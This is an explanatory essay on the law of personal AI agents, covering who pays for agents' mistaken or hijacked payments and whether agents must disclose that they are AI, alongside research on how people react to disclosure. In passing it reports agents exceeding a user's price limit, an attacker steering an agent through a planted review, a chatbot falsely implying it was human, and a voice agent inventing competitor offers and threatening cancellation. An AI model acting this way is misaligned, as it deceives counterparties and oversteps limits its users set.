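These bank account limits do not help a customer who gave a card or code (in the regulation's wording, "furnished" an access device) to the person who made the transfer. If a relative or colleague spends more than the customer allowed, the customer bears the whole loss until they tell the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers.

BankersOnline, a site for bank staff, discusses a customer whose daughter had a card for her legal expenses and also used it to pay her boyfriend's bail. The customer wanted the bail money back, but according to the site, the bank didn't owe it.

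Nora's agent is much like the daughter, except that it isn't a person. The CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions* defines a person as a human being or an organisation. Nora could therefore argue that the exception doesn't apply because she furnished her login to software.

However, this argument also undermines her claim. A transfer is unauthorised only if some other *person* started it. If the software is her tool, Nora started the transfer herself. If the provider counts as the other person, it is an organisation she gave her login to, which puts it in the same position as the daughter. When the agent makes a mistake, Nora seems to lose on either reading. The hotel room might also count as a benefit to her, which would defeat the claim by itself.

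A hijacking is different because it involves another person, the attacker. The CFPB treats a transfer as unauthorised when a fraudster hacks into a customer's phone and pays from the mobile wallet, even though the customer willingly gave their card details to the wallet's provider. An attacker who makes Nora's agent send them money is doing something similar. Her bank could reply that the attacker only deceived the agent, and that Regulation E generally doesn't protect customers who are deceived into making a payment themselves. The comparison with a hacked phone is better when the attacker dictated the payment and received the money, while the comparison with a deceived customer is better when a planted review merely steered the agent towards an expensive hotel.

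Lawyers disagree about whether the customer or the bank bears the loss when an agent makes a mistake. According to legal commentary on Mondaq, Regulation E presumes that a transfer is authorised once the customer has given the agent credentials, even if the agent goes beyond what the customer intended. The law firm Dickinson Bradshaw (2026) warns that banks could have to cover agents' mistakes, since they must also correct "incorrect" transfers. That seems less likely in the hotel case, where the bank correctly paid the price the hotel charged. The Consumer Bankers Association considers the question open, and the payment-dispute company Chargeflow (2026) found no CFPB rule or guidance on AI agents as of November.

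### Credit cards

Regulation Z, which covers US credit cards, has a lower limit but a broader test of authority. Cardholders are liable for at most $50 of unauthorised use, but a payment counts as authorised if the person who made it had actual, implied or apparent authority. Apparent authority could easily cover an agent that uses a saved card in the cardholder's own account. The major card networks promise that cardholders won't pay anything for unauthorised use, but Nora would still have to show that the booking was unauthorised.

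Credit cards give her another option. According to the Mondaq commentary, a cardholder can dispute a charge for goods or services that they didn't accept or that weren't delivered as agreed. This would help if the hotel had no room for her, but probably not if it held exactly the room her agent had booked.

### The United Kingdom

Under the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017, a bank must normally refund a payment if the customer did not consent to it in the way agreed with the bank. The customer bears at most £35 of the loss from a lost or stolen card or login, but can bear all of it if they were grossly negligent with their login. In the United States, negligence does not affect the customer's liability under Regulation E. Nora would therefore do worse in Britain than under Regulation E if a British court decided that giving a banking password to an agent was grossly negligent. She would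 do better if it decided that her consent covered only rooms under $300.

The UK government has acknowledged that these rules predate modern AI. In a consultation that closed on 6 October 2026, the Treasury asked whether the provisions on consent, authentication and liability for unauthorised payments need updating for agents. The Financial Conduct Authority had already named agentic payments as an open policy question in its priorities for the year, according to Payment Expert (2026), but neither step changed the rules.

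### What the providers' terms offer

Nora's contract with the provider is unlikely to make up the difference. OpenAI's US consumer terms of December 2024, which predate its dots, limited its liability to the greater of $100 and what the customer had paid for the service in the previous 12 months. Under such a cap, a customer who had paid $20 a month for a year could recover at most $240 of a $900 loss, even if OpenAI was clearly at fault. The purchase protections for Muse and American Express's promised cover for agents' errors offer more, but both have conditions.

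However, US law on electronic transfers voids any agreement that waives the customer's statutory protection, no matter who the agreement is with. So where the law protects Nora against an unauthorised transfer, a provider's terms can't remove that protection.

### Why Air Canada's chatbot was an easier case

No court appears to have ruled yet on whether a personal agent's purchase binds a principal who had forbidden it. The lawsuit between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity concerns a different question, an agent's access to a website. People often cite *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a Canadian tribunal decided in February 2024. The airline's chatbot had told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline refused to pay because its policy required him to apply beforehand, and it suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The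 tribunal rejected that argument and awarded him about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

That was easier because Air Canada had put the chatbot on its own website to speak to its customers. The airline chose the software, benefited from it and could correct its answers, and it was the company Moffatt had trusted. With a personal agent, those roles belong to different parties. Nora uses the agent and benefits from it, the provider controls how it works, and the hotel relies on a booking from software it never chose. The tribunal's reasoning suggests that "the AI did it" is a poor defence, but it doesn't help a court choose between Nora and her provider.

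California has since written part of that reasoning into law. Vogel says the statute prevents companies from escaping civil liability by arguing that an AI acted autonomously. The wording also covers people who merely use AI, so it could stop Nora from making the same argument. The statute only removes a defence, so whoever sues still has to prove their case.

### Loyalty and the cost of mistakes

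A human agent owes the principal loyalty. As the Consumer Bankers Association explains, an agent with divided loyalties must normally disclose them and get the principal's informed consent. For example, an estate agent who works for a homebuyer but takes money from someone else has to tell the buyer. Software can't owe such a duty, but its provider could. A court might find that the provider is Nora's legal agent and acts for her through its software. It would look at how the service works as well as at any statement in the terms that the provider is not her agent.

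If hotels paid the provider a 5% commission, it would earn $45 on Nora's $900 room and less than $15 on any room within her limit. A duty of loyalty would require it to disclose the commission and get her consent. Article 12 of the European Law Institute's model rules also deals with conflicts of interest, and article 15 would require a provider to warn users about trading partners it knows to be problematic. US law may already cover the worst cases. Participants at the bankers' symposium thought that an agent that claimed to work for the consumer while secretly favouring someone else could break the ban on deceptive practices.

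Loyalty wouldn't prevent honest mistakes. A well-meaning provider that earns no commission could still sell Nora an agent that ignores a price limit. To recover her loss, she would need the provider to owe her a duty of care, or a rule that makes it pay for certain errors even if it wasn't careless. Vogel asks companies to settle before launch who investigates an agent's unauthorised actions, who can stop them and how users get compensation. She also mentions a proposal by Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy to apply the federal law against hacking to anyone who builds or runs an agent that does reckless damage, but an ordinary booking mistake would rarely be reckless.

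There is a good case for making the provider pay when an agent breaks a clear limit. The provider can build the check, whereas the hotel can't see the limit and Nora can't inspect the software. The provider can also spread the cost. If, for illustration, one booking in 1,000 went wrong by $600, compensation would add 60 cents to the average booking. Some customers would blame the agent after changing their minds, so the provider would need reliable records of what they had asked for. Tang worries that some of the European Law Institute's liability rules would burden providers too heavily and discourage innovation. Dirk Staudenmayer, a European Commission official, also thinks some of the institute's provisions may go too far.

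Contracts may change before the law does. The European Law Institute is working with UNCITRAL on standard terms for automated contracts and digital assistants, a project due to run until March 2027. A provider could then promise to cover purchases that break a customer's stated limit, though it would not have to.

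## Whether the law requires the agent to say it is an AI

Contract law determines who pays when an agent goes wrong, but it doesn't give the people the agent contacts a general right to know that it is an AI. Other laws give some people that right in some places.

Suppose Nora wants to sell her bicycle and take her mother out to dinner. Her agent finds a notice from Tom, a stranger looking for a used bicycle, and emails him from Nora's address to offer hers for $80. It then phones a restaurant in a human-sounding voice and books a table in her name. Neither Tom nor the host who answers the phone learns that an AI is involved. Nora never thought about whether they should be told, and she didn't ask the agent to hide it.

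### The European Union's rule for providers

The widest duty is in Article 50(1) of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. According to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 50* page, providers must design AI systems that interact directly with people so that the people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The information must be clear and reach them no later than the first interaction.

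This duty has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law from July, left that date unchanged. It gave providers of existing systems until 2 December to meet a separate obligation to add machine-readable marks to the content those systems generate.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) apply the rule to agents that make bookings, manage correspondence or negotiate contracts. If a provider can't tell in advance whether an agent will be dealing with a human, the agent should say it is an AI whenever a human is reasonably likely to be at the other end. The rule also covers people acting for a company, so the restaurant's host has the same protection as Tom.

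The Commission's examples of disclosure are an AI label at the top of an email and a spoken statement at the start of a call. A notice in the terms of service, an invisible watermark, a distinctive tone or a vague reference to an "assistant" is not enough. Grok Bot, which introduces itself as a virtual assistant, might therefore need a clearer introduction if it began making calls in Europe.

Telling someone once, at the start, that it is an AI is usually enough, but the agent has to tell each new person. If the host hands the phone to the manager, the agent should say it again. It also has to say so whenever someone asks.

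In its guidelines, the Commission also wants agents to name the person they act for. Article 50(1) doesn't mention this, and the guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively. A provider whose agent disclosed that it was an AI but didn't name the person it acted for would have a reasonable defence.

The exception for obvious cases is unlikely to help Nora's provider. The Commission limits it to situations with "almost no doubt left" and doesn't accept that people will recognise an agent just because they know agents exist. The provider can't rely on the exception if the agent could contact children, elderly people or others who may find AI harder to recognise. One of the Commission's examples of an obvious case is a coding assistant that only professional developers can use, whereas an email from Nora's own address, in her style and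 signed with her name, looks like she wrote it.

A message also falls outside the rule if a human has properly reviewed and sent it. If the agent drafts the email to Tom and Nora reads it and sends it herself, the agent isn't dealing with him directly. But the Commission warns that the possibility of human review doesn't remove the duty. The rule is less clear when Nora taps "allow" and the agent sends the email. If she approved it by reflex, she hardly reviewed it. Tom's right to know would then depend on how closely she read the email, which neither he nor a regulator could easily check. A careful provider would therefore add the label.

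### Who owes the duty when the user is a private person

The AI Act distinguishes between providers, which offer a system under their own name, and deployers, which use one. People who use AI for a purely personal, non-professional activity don't count as deployers. Selling one old bicycle and booking a family dinner both seem to fit that description, so Nora probably isn't a deployer. The Act may still cover her agent's messages, because it also regulates providers.

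That would be a mistake, because the duty in Article 50(1) applies only to providers, as Lexgo's *AI & Transparency series* stresses. The Commission confirms that a user's private purpose doesn't change the provider's duty. If Nora used Muse, Meta would therefore have to make sure that Tom and the host knew about the AI, although neither had a contract with Meta.

Nora would have no duty under Article 50(1) to tell them the agent is an AI, even if she preferred them not to know. But her provider couldn't simply leave the choice to her. The Commission expects the provider to keep people informed regardless of who uses the system, so the provider would find it hard to defend a setting that let her turn off the label.

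Nora's private status does matter if the agent copies her voice. Article 50(4) requires deployers to disclose deep fakes, which would probably include a call in a cloned voice. A company would have to disclose such a call, but Nora wouldn't if her agent rang her mother. The agent's provider would still have to ensure that her mother knew she was talking to an AI.

The rule is weaker for agents that people run themselves, such as OpenClaw. Article 50 covers open-source systems, but not open-source components that aren't AI systems on their own. If OpenClaw counts as a system, its publisher has to build in the disclosure. Nora could then remove the disclosure from her own copy, and as a private user she might not be breaking Article 50.

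The Act can also apply to a provider outside the EU if people in the EU receive its agent's messages. If Nora lives in Chicago and her agent calls a restaurant in Lisbon, her American provider may have to ensure that the host is told the caller is an AI. However, the Commission says that incidental or unforeseeable use in the EU shouldn't be enough to trigger the duty if the provider doesn't offer the agent there. A provider that advertises help with foreign travel would find it hard to argue that the Lisbon call was unforeseeable.

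The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two, so a start-up with a turnover of €10 million would pay at most €300,000. Tom could complain to the authorities, but he would first have to find out that he had been writing to an AI.

### California's bot law

California passed its bot disclosure law, SB 1001, in 2018, and it took effect in July 2019. *Business and Professions Code section 17941* makes it illegal to use a bot to communicate online with someone in California with the intent to mislead them about its artificial identity. The ban applies only if the purpose is to knowingly deceive the person about the content of the communication in order to encourage a purchase or sale or to influence a vote. A user who clearly discloses the bot isn't liable.

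Unlike the AI Act, this law applies to the person who uses the bot, so in principle it could apply to Nora. The email to Tom is clearly meant to bring about a sale. She might argue that selling one used bicycle isn't a "commercial transaction", but she probably doesn't need that argument, because she didn't intend to mislead him. She forgot to mention the AI but wasn't trying to hide it, and the email didn't deceive Tom about the bicycle or its price.

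If one of the buyers had been in California, a prosecutor could cite Matt Robb's instruction to Muse to keep its chats "short, casual, and human" as evidence that he wanted buyers to think they were talking to a person. Robb could reply that he only cared about the tone. Muse's false message to a buyer, "Yep I'm here!", would be weak evidence against Robb because he didn't know about it, and the law requires knowing deception.

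Suppose instead that Nora tells her agent to pretend to be her and to invent another buyer who has offered $100. She then intends to mislead Tom about the AI and deceive him about the offer in order to make a sale. Even then, the agent may not be a "bot". The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025) summarises the current definition as an automated online account where a person isn't responsible for "all or substantially all" of the actions or posts. Nora still writes much of her own email, so her account hardly fits. An agent with its own mailbox fits better, even though a separate mailbox is otherwise the safer arrangement.

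The law also applies only "online", a term that covers public-facing websites and apps, including social networks, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 410* analysis. A chat on a marketplace would probably qualify, but a private email might not, and an ordinary phone call to a restaurant wouldn't.

An agent that sells used goods in California can usually stay silent about being an AI, provided its principal isn't using it to deceive buyers about the sale. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, SB 1001 gives individuals no right to sue, so a deceived buyer can't bring a claim under it, although regulators and plaintiffs may try to bring claims under California's unfair competition law.

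Assembly Bill 410 would have removed most of these gaps. It would have required anyone who used a bot to communicate autonomously to make sure that it disclosed itself in its first message, answered truthfully when asked, and didn't try to pass as human. The user's intent and the message's purpose would no longer have mattered. The new definition of a bot covered applications as well as accounts, if a reasonable person could believe they were human. Each violation could have cost $1,000.

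Under that bill, Nora would probably have had to disclose the agent to Tom, and perhaps to the host as well. The privacy group Oakland Privacy opposed the bill, and it stalled in committee in August 2025. California's narrower 2018 rule still applies.

### Utah, Maine and Texas

The Utah Code's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) chapter requires a "supplier" that uses generative AI in a consumer transaction to disclose it if the consumer clearly asks whether they are dealing with a human or an AI. People in licensed occupations must disclose high-risk uses, such as medical advice, even if no one asks. A violation can bring a fine of up to $2,500, but a business is safe from enforcement if its AI identifies itself as an AI at the outset and throughout the conversation.

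A supplier is, roughly, someone who regularly does business with consumers. Nora isn't a supplier, because she sells only one bicycle. Her provider is a supplier when it sells her a subscription, but the restaurant isn't its customer. So Utah's disclosure rule wouldn't require Nora's agent to answer truthfully even if the restaurant's host asked outright, "Am I talking to a machine?"

Maine's rule applies whether or not the consumer asks. The Maine Legislature's *Maine Revised Statutes* (2025) forbid using a chatbot or other computer technology in trade with a consumer in a way that could make a reasonable consumer think it is human, unless there is a clear notice that it isn't. The law firm Verrill (2025) thinks the rule also covers voice assistants on the phone. Because the rule applies to any "person", Tom would have a better argument in Maine than in Utah. But a court would probably hesitate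 to treat Nora's one-off sale as trade and commerce, and the restaurant isn't a consumer.

In Texas, only government agencies so far have a general duty to tell consumers that they are interacting with an AI. They must do so before or at the time of the interaction (Texas Legislature, 2025). House Bill 914, which state representative Suleman Lalani filed for the 2027 session, would extend this duty to businesses and other private entities. If it passes as filed, it will take effect on 1 September 2027, according to 600 ESPN El Paso's *New Texas Bill Targets AI Customer Service Conversations*.

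The bill would apply to whoever makes an AI system available to interact with consumers. That could conceivably include Nora's provider when its agent writes to Tom, which would bring Texas closer to the EU's approach. But that reading would stretch the bill's reported purpose, which is to let customers know when a business answers them with AI. The host is at work, and so would be even harder to count as a consumer than Tom.

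### California's right to a human

From 1 January 2027, companies in California with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to give their customers access to a human. Under the law, described in CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026), they may not present a customer service chatbot as human, and they must disclose that it is AI if a reasonable person would be misled. When a customer asks for a human, the company must make a good-faith effort to connect them within 15 minutes or schedule an appointment, which must be within one business day according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) describes how software companies are already building this handoff into their products.

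Meta is large enough for the law to apply to it, but its agent, Muse, isn't providing customer service to Tom or the restaurant. The law therefore doesn't require Muse to say it is an AI when it writes or calls on Nora's behalf.

Nora's agent could even use the law itself. Suppose it calls her phone company, reaches a chatbot and asks for a human. The law protects customers, defined as natural persons living in California. The agent isn't a customer, but it is asking on behalf of Nora, who is. If the company has to treat the request as hers, it must try to find an employee to talk to the agent, and this law doesn't require the agent to tell that employee it is an AI.

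The laws in Utah, Maine and California protect consumers from businesses that use AI. If Tom owned a bicycle shop and his chatbot wrote to Nora, most of these laws could apply to him. They protect almost nobody when the consumer is the one using AI, because legislators didn't have consumers' own agents in mind. The main exception is SB 1001, which can apply to a private user, but its conditions are so narrow that it rarely will.

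### Artificial voices on the phone

US phone law deals mainly with whether people have agreed to receive a call. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricts calls that use an artificial or prerecorded voice, and in February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that AI-generated voices are artificial. According to the law firm Lerman Senter, a caller needs the level of consent that the FCC's rules require before making any call with an AI-generated human voice, unless there is an emergency or another exemption. The FCC aimed the ruling at robocalls, but an agent's call isn't exempt just because it is a single call made for one person.

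Whether Nora's agent needs consent to call a restaurant depends partly on what kind of phone the restaurant uses. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress, explains that the consent rules cover mobile phones and non-business landlines. The agent can therefore ring an ordinary business landline without consent, but it generally needs consent beforehand if the host takes bookings on a mobile. It often can't tell from the number which kind of phone it is calling.

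A restaurant that advertises a mobile number for bookings has arguably agreed to calls about bookings, but it may not have agreed to calls from an artificial voice. Nora's sister has not agreed to either kind of call just by having a mobile phone. This probably helps explain why most personal agents call only businesses, and why Grok Bot's terms require users to consent to calls from one another's bots.

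None of these rules requires the voice to say it is an AI. The FCC proposed such a requirement in 2024. EPIC, a privacy organisation, argued in its comments that people should know when they are interacting with an AI. It also wanted explicit consent for calls in which the AI holds a conversation or copies a particular person's voice, but acknowledged that many artificial-voice calls only give simple information, such as the time of a medical appointment. Shankaran, whose company CallSphere sells AI phone agents, describes the rule as still unsettled in 2026 and advises callers to disclose every time anyway.

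The rules on consent to robocalls may change too. In September 2026 the FCC published a draft order, *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (2026), on how people give and withdraw that consent.

With personal agents, it is also unclear whether Nora or her provider is the caller. She asked for the table, but the provider's software chose the number, dialled it and produced the voice. If Nora is the caller, she needs the restaurant's consent, and she has probably never heard of the rule. If the provider is the caller, it has to handle consent for every user's calls, which would give it a strong reason to avoid calling mobile phones.

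An older California rule on recorded calls probably doesn't apply to Nora's agent, because the agent holds a conversation and doesn't play a recording. Under that rule, when an automatic dialling device plays a recorded message, a natural, unrecorded voice must first introduce the call, ask whether the person consents to hear the message and mention any artificial voice. If the rule did apply, disclosure by the agent wouldn't be enough. Nora would have to come to the phone and introduce the call herself, which would defeat the purpose of delegating it.

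### Recording the call

An agent has to process the host's words to answer them, and its provider may keep the audio or a transcript. US federal law generally lets one party to a call record it without telling the other. California and several other states require everyone's consent in many cases. California's requirement covers confidential calls, and its rules for mobile and cordless phones are broader.

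When an agent makes a call, it isn't obvious who the parties are. If the software is only Nora's instrument, she is a party, and her provider might look like an outsider listening in. The provider could reply that it is no more an outsider than the maker of an answering machine, but that argument is weaker if the provider keeps the conversation for its own purposes. A court also might not treat a written transcript as a recording if no audio is saved.

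A cautious provider would have the agent announce any recording at the start of the call. This would deal with consent to the recording, but the host wouldn't learn from it that the caller is an AI, since human callers record calls too.

### The test case under each law

The table assumes that each law applies where Tom and the host are, and that Nora didn't intend to deceive anyone.

| Law | Who must disclose | To whom | When | Result for Nora's agent |
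|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | The provider | Anyone the agent deals with directly, including a business's staff | By the first interaction, unless the AI is obvious | The provider breaks the rule with both the email and the call |
| California's SB 1001 | Whoever uses the bot | People in California, online | When the user would otherwise be using a hidden bot to deceive someone over a sale or vote | Nora may stay silent in the email; the law doesn't cover the call |
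| Utah's AI disclosure law | Suppliers and licensed professionals | Consumers and clients | When a consumer clearly asks; at the start for professionals' high-risk uses | No duty for either, even if the host asks |
| Maine's chatbot law | Anyone using a chatbot in trade with consumers | Consumers | Whenever a reasonable consumer might think it is human | Probably no duty for the email; none for the call |
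| Texas law today | Government agencies | Consumers | Before or at the time of the interaction | No duty for either |
| Texas House Bill 914, if it passes | Businesses and other private entities as well | Consumers | The same, from 1 September 2027 | Possibly a duty on the provider for the email; probably none for the call |
| California's AB 1609, from 1 January 2027 | Businesses with over $500 million in revenue | Their customers in California | When a reasonable person would be misled | No duty for either |
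| US rules on artificial voices | Nobody has to disclose an AI yet | The FCC's proposal would cover people who receive AI calls | During the call, under the proposal | The email isn't covered; the call may need consent if it goes to a mobile |
| US recording laws | Whoever records, in states that require everyone's consent | The other people on the call | Before recording | The email isn't covered; the agent may have to announce a recording, but not that it is an AI |

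## What disclosure does, and whether it should be required

Outside the European Union, the law mostly lets principals and providers decide whether to tell a counterparty that an AI is writing or calling. Their decision depends partly on how people react to being told. Researchers began to measure these reactions soon after Google Duplex showed in 2018 that a machine could pass for a person on the phone.

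### Sales calls and a game of cooperation

*Machines versus Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019) reports a field experiment in which more than 6,200 customers were randomly assigned to receive highly structured sales calls from either a chatbot or a human worker. When customers weren't told they were talking to a chatbot, it sold as well as proficient workers and about four times as well as inexperienced ones. Telling them before the conversation cut purchase rates by more than 79.7%, to roughly the level of inexperienced workers.

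Customers rated the disclosed chatbot as less knowledgeable and less empathetic. Luo and colleagues attribute this to prejudice, since the chatbot was objectively competent. The loss was smaller when the disclosure came late in the call and among customers who had used AI before.

People who get a sales call are often looking for a reason to end it, and learning that the caller is a machine gives them one. A restaurant has a reason to stay on the line, because the caller wants to book a table, so Nora's agent would probably lose much less than 80% of its bookings by saying it is a machine. But the 80% loss explains why a company that sells by phone would rather not disclose this.

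In the other early experiment, which involved repeated dealings, Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) had 698 people play at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma (*Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*). In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate. Each earns more by refusing, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both refuse.

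The researchers told 180 of the 350 people who played with a human that their partner was a bot, and 160 of the 348 who played with a bot that their partner was human. This separates the effect of what people are told about their partner from the effect of how the partner plays.

The bot's partners cooperated in 46% of rounds, compared with 41% for people playing with humans. Disclosure reduced cooperation with the bot by about ten percentage points, which cancelled its advantage. The gap was too small to detect in the first round, appeared in the second, and never closed, even though the bot kept rewarding cooperation. The researchers told another 190 players that people do better when they treat the bot as if it were human, but this made essentially no difference. Players who cooperated more also tended to earn more, so people who distrusted the bot probably lowered their own earnings too.

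### Trust in people who admit to using AI

A principal may worry less about how people treat the agent than about what they will think of her. In *The Transparency Dilemma*, Schilke and Reimann (2025) studied how disclosing AI use affects trust in the person who used it. They ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. The tasks ranged from communications to data analysis and art, and the people using AI included supervisors, subordinates and professors.

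Schilke and Reimann found that trust fell whether people disclosed their use of AI voluntarily or because they had to. It fell less, but still fell, among people who liked technology and thought AI was accurate. However, people lost more trust when a third party exposed the use of AI than when the user admitted it.

Whether silence is better for Nora's reputation therefore depends on how likely she is to be caught. Let *d* be the trust she loses by disclosing, *e* the larger amount she loses if somebody exposes her, and *q* the chance of exposure. If she stays silent, she loses *qe* on average, so silence is better only if *q* is less than *d*/*e*. If exposure lost her twice as much trust as disclosure, the chance of exposure would have to be below 50%. Her sister will probably mention the message next time they talk, so Nora should tell her. Tom, who might buy her bicycle and never write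 again, is very unlikely to find out. People therefore have much more self-interested reason to disclose to friends and family than to strangers, so strangers are the people most likely to need a rule.

The people in these experiments had used AI as a tool for their own work. If an agent answers without its user's involvement, people could lose more trust in her, because she didn't write or read the message, or lose less, because they blame the software.

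### When the AI decides for somebody else

*Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* covers a situation closer to using a personal agent. In this 2025 study, 2,905 people played five short economic games in pairs, and ChatGPT could take over one player's decisions. That player still received the money, so anyone who treated ChatGPT worse was taking money from a person. People did treat it worse in all five games. The table shows four of the results.

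| Decision | When a person decided for the other side | When ChatGPT decided for that person |
|---|---|---|
| Trusting the other player with money | 74% | 62% |
| Cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma | 56% | 49% |
| Cooperating in a stag hunt, where it pays if the other player does too | 76% | 70% |
| Average offer when dividing a sum | 4.81 | 4.53 |

Some participants answered seven questions about themselves, such as whether they preferred fairness or efficiency, and ChatGPT then made decisions for them based on their answers. Their partners knew this but treated ChatGPT no better. An agent that has learned Nora's preferences may serve her better, but people won't necessarily treat it as they would treat her.

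The penalty disappeared when players knew only that ChatGPT *might* be deciding. The experiment may also exaggerate the penalty where it did appear. Players who would learn whether they faced ChatGPT made their decisions for both cases together, which invites people to treat the two differently, whereas a restaurant host taking a call has only one caller to consider. The study also suggests that a duty to disclose wouldn't deter many people from using agents, since participants delegated nearly as many decisions when the other side would know (38%) as when it wouldn't.

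### Businesses that hang up

There is much less evidence about real calls. Owen (2026), in *What Muse's paid-only AI phone calls mean for you*, cites a TechCrunch report from November that many businesses hang up on AI callers, but gives no figure. In Meta's own tests, Muse's AI callers succeeded much less often than human ones, but this may be because they misunderstood people or failed to navigate phone menus.

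In the best-described refusal, Dave Strauss, co-owner of the London restaurant Bouchon Racine, took a call from a very realistic voice that seemed slightly off (Faisal, 2026, *AI Booking Bots Are Flooding UK Restaurants*). He asked whether it was a bot. It replied, "Yes this is an AI booking process", and he told it never to call again. The story appeared days after Muse launched in Britain, but *UK Restaurants Push Back on AI Booking Bots After Meta's Muse Launch* (Kowalski, 2026) notes that nobody has confirmed that Muse made such calls. Meta had announced the calling feature only for US businesses, so the caller may well have been another agent. According to Business Quarter's *AI agents complicate restaurant booking operations* (2026), there are no comprehensive figures on how much trouble agents cause British restaurants.

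The only counts of how businesses respond to AI callers come from Invoca (2025), which sells software for tracking business calls. It studied calls made between July and November 2025 in which Google's AI asked local businesses for prices. Businesses left 26% of the calls unanswered and gave no price in 48% of those they answered, so about 38% of calls produced a price (0.74 × 0.52). These figures don't isolate the effect of disclosure. Businesses that didn't pick up never heard it, and many plumbers and pest controllers won't quote anyone a price without a visit. Invoca also doesn't give the rates for human callers or count how many businesses hung up.

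We can therefore say that some businesses hang up on AI callers, but not how many do, or whether an introduction makes it more likely. A provider could find out by having the same agent make the same kind of call with different introductions. Google may already have much of the data, because Gemini introduces itself as an AI and Google could count how many calls end in the first few seconds.

The experiments can't fill this gap. Luo and colleagues studied a company's chatbot selling to consumers, and Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues used an algorithm that only chose moves in a game. Both systems were far less capable than the agents of 2026. Most participants were also meeting an artificial partner of this kind for the first time, whereas a busy receptionist may soon hear from several agents a day. Speech Technology's *The Dilemma of AI Transparency* predicts that people will get over their prejudice,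 so that transparency will work better in the long run. Experienced customers reacted more mildly in the sales experiment, which supports this prediction, but the 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma don't support it. Experience could also make receptionists warier if agents' bookings keep falling through.

### Arguments for a duty

The argument from consent is that people can't choose whether to deal with a machine unless they know it is one. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues make this argument even though their own results show a downside to disclosure. They say the people dealing with the machine must make that choice, or else the machine violates their autonomy and dignity. They also offer the reply that a machine can't ask permission to pass as human without revealing that it's a machine, but a society could agree on a policy in advance. Orchestras did something similar when they put musicians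 behind a screen at auditions so that juries couldn't see who was playing.

The comparison isn't very convincing. A jury knows the screen is there, and the screen hides something that shouldn't affect its decision. Nora's receptionist doesn't know that anything is hidden, and how far the receptionist relies on the answer to a medical question should depend on whether Nora has seen the question.

Disclosure can also save people time. ADM+S Centre's *AI cold-calling “real estate assistant” raises issues of consent, trust and transparency* (2026) describes a radio host in Brisbane who took several minutes to realise that "Daniel", who was calling about property, was an AI. Personal agents could make many more such calls, because they don't stop out of boredom or embarrassment. Kowalski notes that Meta allows up to 20 Muse calls a day, according to its help page. Disclosure lets people end a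 call sooner, but only after they have picked up the phone. It doesn't reduce the number of calls, so a lower daily limit would save more time.

People who know about the agent can also watch for its mistakes. With that knowledge, the keyboard buyer who drove to Matt Robb's building might have asked for confirmation first. Amanda Signorelli, co-owner of the Golden Steer in New York, says that AI bookings are the most likely to be cancelled and to contain errors, such as a table for five booked for a party of two (Barmann, 2026, *AI Is Quickly Driving Restaurant Managers Bonkers, On Multiple Fronts*). She may be judging them too harshly, because restaurants can count only the AI bookings they recognise, which are probably the clumsier ones. If agents identified themselves, her staff could check the details of every AI booking and find out whether she is right.

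Manipulation is harder to guard against. Business Insider's *I made a voice agent to call my internet provider* (2025) describes an agent that used a clone of the reporter's voice to ask for a lower bill. It made up cheaper offers from competitors and repeatedly threatened to cancel. The representative showed no sign of suspecting an AI but still refused the discount, and the reporter ended the call because she feared the agent would get her internet cut off. Knowing that the caller was an AI would have given the representative a reason to check the offers and to confirm any cancellation with the customer. It wouldn't have shown which offers were false, though, and human customers bluff too.

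Brent Mittelstadt, who studies data and AI ethics at the University of Oxford, makes a broader case in Nature Middle East (2019). He hopes people will have a right to know that they are dealing with an AI in most situations, or at least where the interaction could cause material or psychological harm. He warns that dealing with another person has social benefits that are hard to measure and easy to lose in the pursuit of efficiency. If Nora's friends discover that an agent wrote some of her messages, they may start to doubt the rest.

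The evidence is mixed. Players who only suspected that ChatGPT was involved didn't become less trusting, but people did lose trust when someone exposed the use of AI. A duty to disclose could also help fraudsters who ignore it, because once honest agents identify themselves, people may assume that any unlabelled message comes from a human.

### Arguments against a general duty

The most practical objection to disclosure is that it lets businesses refuse to deal with people who have done nothing wrong. Strauss wouldn't talk to the AI that called him, whatever its user wanted. But a restaurant may have good reasons for preferring to speak to its customers, and hiding the agent would take away that choice. Nora can also call any restaurant that refuses her agent. If one in five hung up on it, she would have to make a fifth of the calls herself instead of all of them.

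This reply doesn't work for someone who can't easily use the phone because of a speech impairment or severe anxiety. Tom Loosemore, a British specialist in digital public services, raises the point in *AI Agents Hit The Phones* (Loosemore, 2026). He asks whether accepting a call from Muse could count as a "reasonable adjustment", the British legal term for a change an organisation must make so that disabled people can use its services. He also worries that people will misuse equality law to force businesses to deal with their agents.

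Requiring businesses to accept AI agents' calls would help disabled people more than letting the agents hide that they are AI, because hiding works only until the person who answers notices. US disability law already requires businesses to treat relay calls, in which an operator passes on what a deaf caller types, like any other call. Extending this rule to AI agents would be harder, because a business can't tell which callers need an agent and shouldn't make them explain their disability.

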